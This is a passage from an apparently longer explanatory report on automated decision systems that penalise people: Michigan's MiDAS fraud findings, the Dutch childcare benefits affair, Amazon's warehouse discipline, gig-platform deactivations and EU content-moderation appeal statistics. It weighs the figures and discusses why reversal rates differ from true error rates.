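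The conflict often arose because the agency averaged the wages an employer reported for a quarter over every week of that quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other seven weeks. Her averaged pay is about $462 a week, so she appears to have worked throughout the seven weeks for which she reported no wages. MiDAS could turn this into a finding of dishonesty. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that innocent people had received fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

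The agency later reviewed roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. It began with the cases the computer had decided alone and re-examined more than 20,000 of them in 2016. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the findings were wrong in 93% of the cases reviewed.

The review then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had some involvement. By May 2017, reviewers had examined 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged quarterly wages accounted for 72% of those reversals. If the 47.5% reversal rate held for the remaining cases, Michigan made wrong fraud findings in about 33,000 of its 50,000 cases.

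The lower error rate suggests that staff caught some mistakes, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, officials had taken part in thousands of accusations that the agency later withdrew. Some people whose findings were overturned may have lied, because the agency reversed cases based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers were slow to help. This rule put the burden of proof back on the agency, unlike Robodebt, which had shifted it to welfare recipients.

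Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, only 8% of the fraud findings that claimants contested were upheld on appeal. People with a good case may be more likely to appeal, so this figure could overstate the error rate, but it is close to what the agency found in its own review.

The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so many missed the deadline to appeal. Those who did appeal faced longer waits. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Claimants took time off work and lawyers travelled to fraud hearings, only to find that the case had been dropped.

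The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and gave the decisions to trained staff. By May 2017 it had paid $722,093 in refunds on the cases reversed in the second stage of its review. It owed a refund in only 13% of those cases, because in many it had never collected the penalty.

Claimants also sued. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a case against agency officials and contractors, a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that due process claims against the officials could go ahead. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. That October, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

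### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority tried to find incorrect and fraudulent claims for childcare benefit by using a model to give applications a risk score. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality.

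This model sent the applications with the highest scores to officials for manual review, rather than issuing debt notices. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. An official in that position knows only that a family is suspect. They have no specific claim to check or disprove, and can clear the family only by overruling an unexplained score, which automation bias makes even harder.

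Being on the tax authority's blacklist of possible fraudsters also raised a family's risk score for childcare benefit, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. An official who saw the high score could then mistake an earlier suspicion for new evidence.

The Dutch tax authority acknowledged that its model was more likely to give people with lower incomes a high-risk score. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reported that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with incomes below €20,000. This figure does not show how far the model singled out poor families unless we also know how many applicants had low incomes. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's treatment of dual nationality illegal and discriminatory.

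DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) covers the parliamentary inquiry into the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. The inquiry blamed politicians and the press for stirring up alarm, and described those in power as "blind to people, blind to justice". A model selected the files, but people handled the cases under rules that came from the hard line on fraud that officials, ministers and members of parliament had wanted.

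The false accusations came to light in 2018. The tax office stopped using the model in July 2020, after a report by the consultancy KPMG. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, according to AP's *Dutch watchdog slams tax office fraud list as privacy breach* (2021). DutchNews (2022) reports that the data protection authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million over the childcare benefit cases and the finance ministry €3.7 million over the blacklist.

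Affected parents received compensation of €30,000 or more. The ministry may also have paid many people who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which drew on internal documents and seven people closely involved. These sources put the number of parents wrongly compensated at 20,000 or more and said that officials had warned about it. At €30,000 each, those payments would total at least €600 million.

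### What ended each system

| System | Early warning | What ended it | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government lawyers' advice, late 2014 | Court challenges and the Solicitor-General's advice, 2019 | Five years |
| Automatic findings in MiDAS | Appeals backlog at its peak, April 2015 | The agency's own decision, August 2015 | At least four months |
| Dutch risk model | Public exposure, 2018 | Withdrawal after KPMG's report, July 2020 | About two years |

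Courts were decisive in Australia, but only once a case reached a level where a ruling would affect everyone. Until then, the department could concede one person's case and keep applying the rule to others, as it tried to do with Masterton. Michigan's agency also dropped individual cases at hearings. An agency that concedes only the cases people fight can keep collecting from everyone else, including those who never received the agency's letter. In Michigan, the main court rulings came after the automatic findings had stopped, and they helped claimants get compensation.

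Auditors and other watchdogs had less effect on how long the systems ran. Michigan's state auditor published its findings in 2016, after the agency had gone back to human decisions, although the audits did provide official figures for the damage. In Australia, the Ombudsman's investigation probably helped prolong Robodebt, because ministers could cite a favourable report that rested partly on false information. The Dutch regulator imposed its fines after the model was no longer in use.

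In Australia, journalists made the errors public within months of the full launch. Their reporting led to a pause and some repairs, but the income averaging continued. FOX 17 had been reporting on MiDAS for about a year by April 2016, so its coverage may have added to the pressure on the agency before automatic findings ended. Press attention can also add to pressure for tougher enforcement, as the Dutch inquiry found.

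The earliest warning and the quickest end both came from inside government. Australian government lawyers identified the central legal problem with Robodebt before it began, but they could not stop it, and the managers who could had promised savings that depended on it. In Michigan, the agency running the system switched off the automatic findings itself. Its 2017 announcement did not explain why, so outside pressure may have mattered as much as any internal check.

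The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several aimed at these failures. It proposed creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, publishing important tribunal rulings, and legally requiring officials to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended that the government not collect a debt while the person is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows this. That protection works only for people who know about the debt. The department's letters to Amato had gone to her old address, so she could not have disputed her debt before it took her tax refund.

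## How do employers and work platforms discipline by software?

In September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that investigates unfair labour practices, to defend the dismissal of a warehouse worker. She wrote that Amazon's system tracks each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". Lecher (2019) made the letter public in The Verge, in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees*. According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at its Baltimore warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly 10% of the workforce there.

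Amazon told Lecher that supervisors could override the process, then said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed anyone. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that the company said its lawyer had misdescribed the system's powers and that it was correcting the record with the labour board. The lawyer had said that managers asked workers each day about unexplained absences from their stations and could stop a warning if they accepted the answer, but that after several warnings the system ended the person's employment automatically.

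The two accounts differ over what happened when a manager did nothing. A dismissal that goes ahead unless a manager stops it can happen without anyone reviewing it, whereas if it needs a manager's approval, somebody at least has the chance to review it. Each account was also useful to Amazon. A lawyer defending a dismissal benefits from describing a process in which no supervisor could have acted out of spite, while a company facing headlines about robots firing people benefits from saying that a supervisor was involved.

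### Idle time at the Staten Island warehouse

Amazon's instructions for another warehouse, on Staten Island in New York, gave managers much more to do. Its *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* cover "time off task", or TOT, the minutes when a worker's scanner is inactive. Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon's Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022) dates the guidelines to 2019 and describes other documents that Amazon's lawyers filed alongside them.

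The software added up each worker's idle gaps of five minutes or more. On each shift, each manager used it to find the "top offender", the person with the most idle time, and asked that person to explain the gaps. The manager subtracted any time that had a good reason, such as a broken workstation, and the remaining minutes determined the penalty. The manager could then move on to the next person on the list.

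| Unexcused idle time in a day | No warning in the past year | After a first written warning | After a final written warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 minutes | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 60–119 minutes | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 120 minutes or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

A worker who lost half an hour on each of three days in a year could therefore lose the job. Human resources staff had to approve each penalty. If the total indicated a final warning or dismissal, the manager and a human resources officer questioned the worker in an office and took a written statement. Workers with at least 90 days' service could appeal against some penalties to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of fellow workers, but agency staff could not.

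One of Amazon's sample forms shows how a manager was supposed to weigh the gaps. The manager excused ten minutes in the bathroom and five minutes of equipment trouble, but not fifteen minutes during which the worker had gone to one floor and been sent to another, ten minutes of talking to a colleague, or eleven minutes the worker could not remember. The unexcused gaps totaled 36 minutes, enough for a first written warning. In a real case from 2019, the scanner showed 3 hours 57 minutes of inactivity in one day. The worker could account for 1 hour 12 minutes, and Amazon dismissed the worker over the remaining 2 hours 45 minutes.

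A manager reviewed each case, heard the worker first and could change the total. But the worker had to justify each gap, much as Robodebt's recipients had to disprove their debts. If the worker had forgotten what happened during an eleven-minute gap, all eleven minutes counted. The manager also started from the software's list. Because there was always a top offender, every manager questioned somebody on every shift, even if the whole team had worked hard. Only a total of 30 minutes or more led to a written warning.

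Amazon dismissed 18 Staten Island workers between 1 January and 25 February 2020 for more than two hours of idle time in a single day, according to an internal list that Vice obtained. Amazon has said that idle time and slow work together accounted for less than 1% of its dismissals in 2019. The Baltimore figure of 10% is compatible with this, because it is a share of one warehouse's workforce and covers an earlier period. The Staten Island guidelines do not establish what happened in Baltimore, because they cover idle time and most of the lawyer's letter concerned productivity.

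### Targets that move with the workforce

PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* describes internal Amazon documents that set the expected productivity rate at the level 75% of workers reach or exceed, so by design up to a quarter of the workforce falls below it. Under these rules, the bottom 5% are eligible for written warnings. The third warning is final, and after that the process can "progress to termination".

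Amazon told Lecher that it changed the rates only when more than 75% of workers were meeting them. This would spare workers a sudden increase that most could not manage, but it also means the target can rise if enough slower workers speed up to reach it. One worker told PressProgress that his trainer had advised him to aim for 300 or 350 items an hour because the rate was 400, and that he later heard it was 450.

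California fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 for not giving workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed against the fines, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company had no "fixed quotas" and judged people over a long period, in relation to how the whole site was performing. The Senate HELP Committee, whose staff interviewed workers across the country, dismissed this as a play on words. It accepted that the rates vary by site, job and season, but said workers still had a number to reach. Some of those who sealed small packages said they had to do 600 an hour, or one every six seconds.

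Some workers can also see how they rank. At some warehouses, managers posted everyone's rates in common areas. One worker photographed a message showing that she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour that morning and ranked eighth out of 63 people. Other sites had kiosks where workers could look up their percentile each Thursday.

Many workstations also run games in which a character advances as the worker speeds up, with a leaderboard that includes workers in other buildings. An internal audit tool reported to managers that people who used the games became 20% more productive over time than those who did not. The games may not have caused the whole difference, since faster workers may be more willing to play. Some sites rewarded speed with vending-machine coins or extra unpaid time off, which violated Amazon's written policy on gifts. Workers told the committee that reaching a high rate brought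 no bonus or promotion, only pressure to keep it up.

### How warehouse workers respond to the measures

For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson spent two years studying Amazon warehouse workers, watching their online communities and interviewing 16 of them. They found that the work the system recorded often differed from the work people had done, and that somebody had to step in to resolve the difference. Until that happens, the worker depends on a manager being willing to believe them.

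Workers had developed what they called "tricks" for handling the tracking. Cheon and Erickson compare these with the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where machine operators competed with themselves to beat their quotas. The game relieved boredom and gave the operators a sense of control, but it also made them produce more for the company. On this view, a worker who outwits the scanner is not necessarily rejecting the system. Cheon and Erickson distinguish resistance without any consent from mixtures of the two, which can be active or passive. They argue that recognising how resistance can take the form of consent explains workers' reactions more accurately.

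A trick for gaming a measure may make the number less accurate, as Goodhart's law predicts, but it may also keep the worker working on the system's terms. The research, based on 16 interviews, can show that such tricks exist and what they mean to the people who use them, but not how common they are or how much they distort Amazon's figures. Other responses are plainly harmful. Workers told Vice that they skipped water and bathroom breaks because they feared dismissal, which improves the score without improving the work.

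### Amazon in 2025 and 2026

Amazon has loosened its definition of idle time since the Staten Island guidelines. It once counted any unplanned gap of five minutes or more. In 2024 it told the Senate committee that "unknown idle time" begins once a worker has been logged off without a valid reason for 30 minutes in total, or is logged on but inactive. After an hour of unknown idle time, it said, "time off task" begins. It had also announced, according to NDTV, that it would average time off task over a longer period. Both changes should mean that fewer workers are put at risk by one bad afternoon.

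In December 2025, France's highest administrative court ruled that Amazon may record scanner inactivity of more than ten consecutive minutes, as the trade publication PPC Land reported. The court still fined the company €15 million, down from €32 million, mainly because Amazon kept all its productivity and quality indicators for 31 days without showing why it needed them for so long.

The more recent American disputes are mostly about attendance. Amazon gives its warehouse workers a balance of unpaid time off and deducts missed hours from it. The Teamsters union says in FreightWaves' *Teamsters, Amazon reach agreement on penalties for warehouse walkouts* that Amazon may dismiss workers who run out. Stempel (2025) reported a proposed class action led by Cayla Lyster, a New York warehouse worker with a connective-tissue disorder. She alleges that Amazon put her on unpaid leave, once for almost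 six weeks, while it considered requests such as a chair. She says it then sent emails giving her 48 hours to justify her absences or risk dismissal. A Better Balance, the advocacy group that helped bring the case, says Amazon set up its automated systems to deduct time even for legally protected absences.

These are allegations, and Amazon had no immediate comment on the lawsuit. In March 2026 it settled two related disputes. One was with an Illinois man who said Amazon had dismissed him under its attendance policy after he returned from medical leave (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon, Employee Settle Bias Class Action Over Attendance Policy*, 2026). In the other, Amazon withdrew attendance penalties from workers who had joined lawful strikes (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon to Restore Time Off Deductions for Striking Workers*, 2026).

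An attendance system can record every absence correctly and still punish the wrong person. Lyster claims that Amazon had sent her home on the days in question, not that she was at work. If she is right, the system misclassified the absence, and a supervisor who checked only whether she had been away would have missed the mistake.

Another recent dispute inside Amazon concerns how much freedom managers should have to overrule software that recommends where to move staff during a shift. The software does not discipline anyone. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that managers repeatedly overrode it or switched it off, complaining that it missed what was happening on the floor and overreacted to short slowdowns. According to *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (Shopifreaks, 2026), a newsletter summary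 of Business Insider's reporting, Amazon concluded that recommendations alone would not change the managers' behaviour and made "hard enforcement" its goal for 2026. Amazon defended its disciplinary system in 2019 by pointing to supervisors' power to override it, but the staffing dispute shows that an employer can take such a power away.

### Target's points for lateness and absence

The American retailer Target adopted an unusually explicit ladder of penalties for its store and warehouse workers in September 2026. Burleigh (2026), in *Target is starting to track employees' unexcused lateness and absences*, gives the tariff:

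- a quarter of a point for arriving more than eight minutes late
- one point for missing a shift without a manager's approval
- three points for missing a shift without telling anyone.

A worker must meet a supervisor at three points, may receive counselling at five, and is dismissed at twelve. Points expire after 365 days. A worker would reach twelve points by being late 48 times in a year, missing twelve shifts without approval, or failing to turn up without notice four times.

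The threshold is fixed and known in advance, so workers can add up their own points. Workers at Target don't have to outperform a colleague to keep their jobs, as the slowest packers at Amazon may have to. Managers also have some discretion when points are entered, since a missed shift adds far fewer points if the manager has approved it. Neither Target's statement nor Burleigh's account makes clear who takes the final decision when a worker reaches twelve points, or whether that person may spare someone whose bus route closed. If nobody may make such exceptions, managers are only carrying out a standing rule, even if one of them signs the letter.

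Target employs more than 400,000 people, and Burleigh notes that Walmart and Amazon also have points systems. At that scale, a system that recorded one in a hundred approved medical absences as unexcused would make thousands of errors a year.

### How work platforms deactivate people

Platforms deactivate workers' accounts for low customer ratings, for declining too many jobs, on suspicion of fraud, or because a photograph does not match the one on file. Workers can often dispute this only through the app, whereas a warehouse worker facing dismissal usually has a supervisor to argue with.

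Burcea's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* collects several American cases. Steve McDougall delivered meals by electric bicycle for Uber Eats and DoorDash until Uber closed his account for "fraudulent activity" without further explanation. His income in a good week fell from $900 to $500. He got the account back after an appeal that took several months. An Uber spokesperson said the company resolved 99% of appeals within three days, but that figure includes refusals and doesn't show how long the other 1% take.

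Amie Campbell lost access to her Lyft account after a passenger reported that she had used her phone while driving. She said she always kept it in a holder on the dashboard. The company's representative could not, or did not, tell her when the incident had happened or exactly what she had done, so she could not challenge the allegation or whatever evidence Lyft had examined. Lyft said it investigated safety reports using correspondence, route data, timings and police reports.

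Face checks are meant to stop people lending or renting out their accounts. The app asks the worker for a selfie and compares it with a stored photograph. Keegan Lee failed such a check at DoorDash and lost his account. His weekly earnings fell from $350 to $225, he borrowed money to stay in budget hotels, and he later moved in with his father. DoorDash took three months to approve his appeal.

In Britain, the Uber Eats courier Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black, lost his account in 2021 after the app's selfie checks failed to match him. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and a drivers' union supported his claim of race discrimination. Uber settled the claim in 2024, before a full hearing, so no tribunal decided whether the checks had discriminated against him. Uber said publicly that its checks included "robust human review", but any such review did not prevent him from losing his account.

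### The Australian rider whose rating fell below 85%

In Australia, a tribunal can examine individual deactivations, which gives a rare view of what such reviewers do. In 2024 the federal parliament amended the Fair Work Act to protect platform workers who are not employees from unfair deactivation. An accompanying code, in force since February 2025, requires platforms to warn workers and let them respond, give clear written reasons, and reconsider the decision if the worker asks. The protection covers only people who have worked regularly through a platform for at least six months, so it excludes newer couriers, who have had the least time to build up a record.

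Dozens of drivers have since taken claims to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. Ittimani (2026), writing in The Guardian, reported that Uber had won some of the cases but the commission had repeatedly criticised how quickly the company removed drivers. Uber has a few hundred staff and tens of thousands of drivers in Australia. It replied that it never took the decision to remove a driver lightly, and it declined to discuss individual drivers.

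On 10 April 2026, the commission ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a delivery rider who had lost access after his customer rating fell below 85%. Uber employees had been involved in removing him, but the commission found that they had focused on the automated rating and had not considered what he had to say. It called their approach "illogical and arbitrary". Their involvement therefore looks like rubber-stamping, a problem that Dutch judges also confronted in cases against Uber and its rival Ola.

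A percentage rating can fall below such a threshold by chance. Suppose that 90% of a rider's customers are satisfied over the long run, and that each rating is independent. If the platform looks at his last 100 ratings, the chance that fewer than 85% are positive is about 4%. If it looks only at his last 20, the chance is about 13%. Checking every week adds to the risk. A reviewer could allow for this by checking how many ratings the percentage is based on and by asking the rider, who is most likely to know, whether the bad ones share a cause, such as one restaurant that packs its soup badly.

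Uber's victories suggest that the commission does not treat every use of a rating or an automated flag as unfair, and that a platform can defend a deactivation. An order to reinstate one rider does not by itself change the threshold for everyone else. Unless Uber drops or adjusts the rule, other riders who fall below 85% have to bring their own claims, as people with Robodebts did for years.

### Work allocation on Indian platforms

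Platforms can penalise people without closing their accounts, by sending them less work. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* draws on interviews with 16 Indian platform workers and 21 others who knew the industry. The workers drove passengers, delivered food and groceries, or provided services in people's homes. Some complained that newcomers got more orders and thought the apps favoured people who worked long hours. The workers did not know how the software allocated orders or calculated their ratings, and they described penalties for things outside their control, such as traffic. Some penalties were large enough to wipe out a week's income.

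Software allocated orders and managed performance under rules that people had written, but the workers generally believed that people at the company were making the individual decisions. A worker who thinks a manager has passed him over will look for that manager and ask for another chance. On these platforms he mostly finds a chat service, which the workers said could not handle complicated matters such as penalties, deactivations and missing payments. They wanted a person to take over within a fixed time.

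Workers in the small urban warehouses that supply fast grocery deliveries made similar complaints, saying that rigid targets were not adjusted for floods or extreme heat. The sample is too small to measure how often any of this happens, and one of the researchers used to work for a platform, which gave the study some inside knowledge. The study's account of how orders are allocated nonetheless shows why counts of deactivated accounts miss part of the punishment, since a driver who receives half as many orders as before is still counted as active.

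### How many workers platforms deactivate and reinstate

Counts of closed accounts are incomplete. Burcea cites a 2023 survey of about 900 American app-based drivers in which 40% said that a ride-hailing company had deactivated them in the previous year and 56% said that one had threatened to. The survey covered only people who were still driving, so it included many whose deactivation was temporary or who had moved to another app, and left out anyone who had stopped driving after losing their account. The 40% figure also doesn't distinguish wrongful deactivations from justified ones.

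In 2021 Seattle began giving ride-hailing drivers the right to challenge a deactivation before an arbitrator, and it paid for a centre to represent them. Researchers at the University of Washington found that 80% of drivers who qualified for representation had their deactivations overturned. More than half of all deactivations were for minor matters, such as sending a scan of a document instead of the original. With the centre's help, the median time to get back to work fell from 11 weeks to about six.

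The 80% figure does not represent all deactivated drivers, because the centre took only cases that qualified and people with weak cases may not have applied. It does show that many deactivations could not be justified at a hearing. Drivers of colour won their accounts back at a higher rate than others, which the researchers took as a sign of racial bias in the original decisions. This is plausible, because drivers deactivated on weaker grounds should win more appeals, but differences in who sought help could also explain the pattern.

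A driver who goes even 41 days without pay may lose a leased car before being reinstated, and then have no vehicle to work with. The researchers also heard of drivers facing ruined credit and eviction.

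## How often are online accounts penalised automatically, and how often wrongly?

Most figures on deactivated workers come from surveys and small studies. Much larger datasets exist for social networks, online shops and other platforms in the European Union, because the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to report their decisions. The most common decisions are to remove or hide a single item, such as a post or a product listing, but the data also cover penalties against whole accounts.

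### What platforms have to report

When a platform removes a post or suspends an account because it believes the user has broken the law or its own rules, it must send the user a statement of reasons. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the statement must be clear and specific, cite the law or rule, and disclose any use of automated means. The platform sends a copy, without personal details, to a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023.

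Platforms must also publish summary reports that include error rates for their automated systems. Platforms with 45 million or more users in the EU must do this at least every six months. Since July 2025 platforms have had to use a common template, and the first reports in that format appeared in February 2026.

Users can complain to the platform about a penalty, and Article 20 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the platform to reverse a wrong decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and software may not make them alone. The Act does not require this for the original penalty, so a platform can suspend an account automatically and involve a person only if the user complains. A user whose complaint fails can go to an independent dispute body, but its decisions do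 not bind the platform.

### How many decisions software makes alone

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had marked 43% of them as fully automated. Earlier in the year, the Commission had estimated the share at about half, according to heise online's *50 million times right*. Two of the three most common violations were unsafe or prohibited products and missing consumer information, so much of the total probably concerns goods for sale.

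Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the 630 million statements that the EU's eight largest social networks filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while X marked almost none. X's figure is doubtful because the company filed only about 220,000 statements, and because it dated nearly all the decisions to the day the content appeared, a speed the researchers found implausible without automation.

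Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, described extensive automated moderation in their summary reports but marked none of their 237 million statements in the database as fully automated.

Even the number of decisions is uncertain. A platform's own report and the database should agree on how often it acted on its own initiative to enforce its rules, but for some platforms the two counts were far apart:

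| Platform, second half of 2025 | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |

Differences between platforms therefore partly reflect how each company fills in its forms, so trends within one company are more reliable. TikTok said that software handled 93.8% of its removals in the second half of 2025 without prior human review, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Social Media Today reports a share of 94.1% for the first half of 2026, when TikTok removed about 104 million uploads.

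### How many are account suspensions

No published figure gives the share of decisions that suspend an account. Suspension is not among the three most common restrictions in the database, and Trujillo and colleagues want its format changed to distinguish more clearly between actions against content and actions against accounts. They found that Meta labelled more than 75% of its statements "accounts", which would be at least 178 million in six months. The label does not distinguish real people's accounts from those that spammers create by the thousand.

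The Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The largest platforms reported 827,144 such suspensions in the second half of 2025, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of their reports. Amazon accounted for 384,805 of them and the pornography site Pornhub for 330,091. The total must leave out most bans, because platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

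### How often complaints succeed

Users appealed against 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, the European Commission reported. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reversed all or part of 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. The rates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* vary widely:

| Service | Share of complaints that led to a reversal |
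|---|---|
| YouTube | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | 11.8% |
| TikTok | 46.2% |
| Amazon | 67.1% |
| Google Shopping | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 93.5% |

Facebook and Instagram fell between 30% and 40%. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose how any of them ended.

The quality of first decisions may not fully explain why SHEIN's rate is ten times YouTube's. A seller may get a listing back by supplying a missing document, even if the removal was correct at the time. YouTube may also receive more hopeless complaints. Platforms can suspend people who keep filing manifestly unfounded ones, and YouTube reported 1.5 million such suspensions in six months, 92% of the total for all the largest platforms. Companies also count appeals differently. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, which covers the blogging site Tumblr, gives an approval rate for users' appeals of 42% counting duplicates,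 which would be 47% without them.

Few people go on to an outside dispute body. These bodies decided 7,770 cases against the largest platforms in the second half of 2025, and 85.5% went against the platform. Many of those decisions were probably made by default, so the percentage may overstate how often platforms were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the centre, one of these bodies, may decide for the user without examining anything if a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days. This happened in 72% of its roughly 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In the other 2,907, where it could review the content, it overturned the platform 59% of the time.

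The centre received more than 5,000 disputes about account suspensions that it had the authority to decide, but platforms sent the content it needed in fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those suspensions. The proportion of wrongful suspensions among the thousands of other cases is unknown and could be higher or lower, because the platforms would not or could not supply the evidence needed to judge them.

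### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform imposes 100,000 penalties. A thousand people appeal, and the platform reverses 300 of the penalties. If the reviewers were right each time, the known errors are 0.3% of all penalties and 30% of those appealed. The true error rate depends mainly on the 99,000 penalties that nobody appealed:

| Share of unappealed penalties that were wrong | Total errors | True error rate |
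|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 5,250 | 5.25% |
| 30% | 30,000 | 30% |
| 40% | 39,900 | 39.9% |

The true rate could be below 0.3%. If 100 of the 300 successful appellants had broken the rules and won only because the platform was lenient, and there were no other mistakes, only 200 penalties were wrong. The rate could also be higher than the table suggests if reviewers wrongly rejected some of the other 700 appeals.

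People who appeal are not a random sample of those penalised. Someone who has done nothing wrong and depends on an account for a living has a strong reason to appeal, while a spammer can open another account. This difference pushes the reversal rate above the true error rate. But some innocent people miss the notice, do not understand it or give up, and their cases never enter the appeal statistics.

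Rechecking a random sample of all penalties, whether or not anyone had appealed, would give a better estimate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 90% of all content removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was a mistake. This is well below the 30% to 40% of complaints that led to reversals in the EU, which is to be expected if wronged users are more likely to complain. However, Meta's estimate is worldwide and covers posts, so it does not show how often the company wrongly bans people.

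TikTok's figures are harder to reconcile. It reported removing about 112 million items in the second half of 2025 and said 97.6% of its automated removals were later confirmed as accurate. The other 2.4% would be about 2.5 million mistakes, but TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in the same period. The complaints may have covered other kinds of penalty, or TikTok may have applied a different standard to them. Either way, the 2.4% error rate can't apply to all the decisions that users complained about.

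### Meta's mistaken bans

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram and Facebook. More than 500 contacted the BBC, many of them after Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a former teacher from London who lost his Instagram account in May over such an accusation. He appealed for a month, and the BBC understood that a human moderator then reviewed the case and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case, the company banned him again, this time from Facebook as well.

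Meta admitted in June that it had banned some Facebook Groups by mistake, but it denied a wider problem with Facebook or Instagram. It did not comment on individual users, but it often restored their accounts after the BBC raised their cases, including those of some people whose appeals had failed.

Complaints continued in 2026. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that included the case of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. The business has nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. According to Notebookcheck, Meta never told her which post was the problem, and it rejected her appeal a week later without further review.

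More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta says that people already handle such decisions, although it announced in March that AI would do more of the work on bans and appeals. Its spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said its new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and caught 10% more violations. He said older tools had banned the five accounts a newspaper had asked about. The 13% figure is relative, so it doesn't show how often either the tools or the staff are wrong. If staff were wrong in 10 cases out of 100, for example, the new tools would be wrong in 8.7.

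The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, took its first case about a permanent ban in 2026 and received more than 750 public comments that met its terms. Many came from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material, and some said they had been unable to appeal. The board also noted in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) that Instagram does not temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its content rules. Before a permanent ban, it only stops them from broadcasting live, which many users never do.

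A dispute body may not help these users either. Appeals Centre Europe does not take cases about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts.

### The case for acting before review

Platforms have good reasons not to wait for a person to review every case. Reviewing each of the 21 million daily decisions in the EU database for only 30 seconds would take about 22,000 people working eight hours every day without breaks. Thirty seconds would also be too short for a person to meaningfully review a case like Ryan's.

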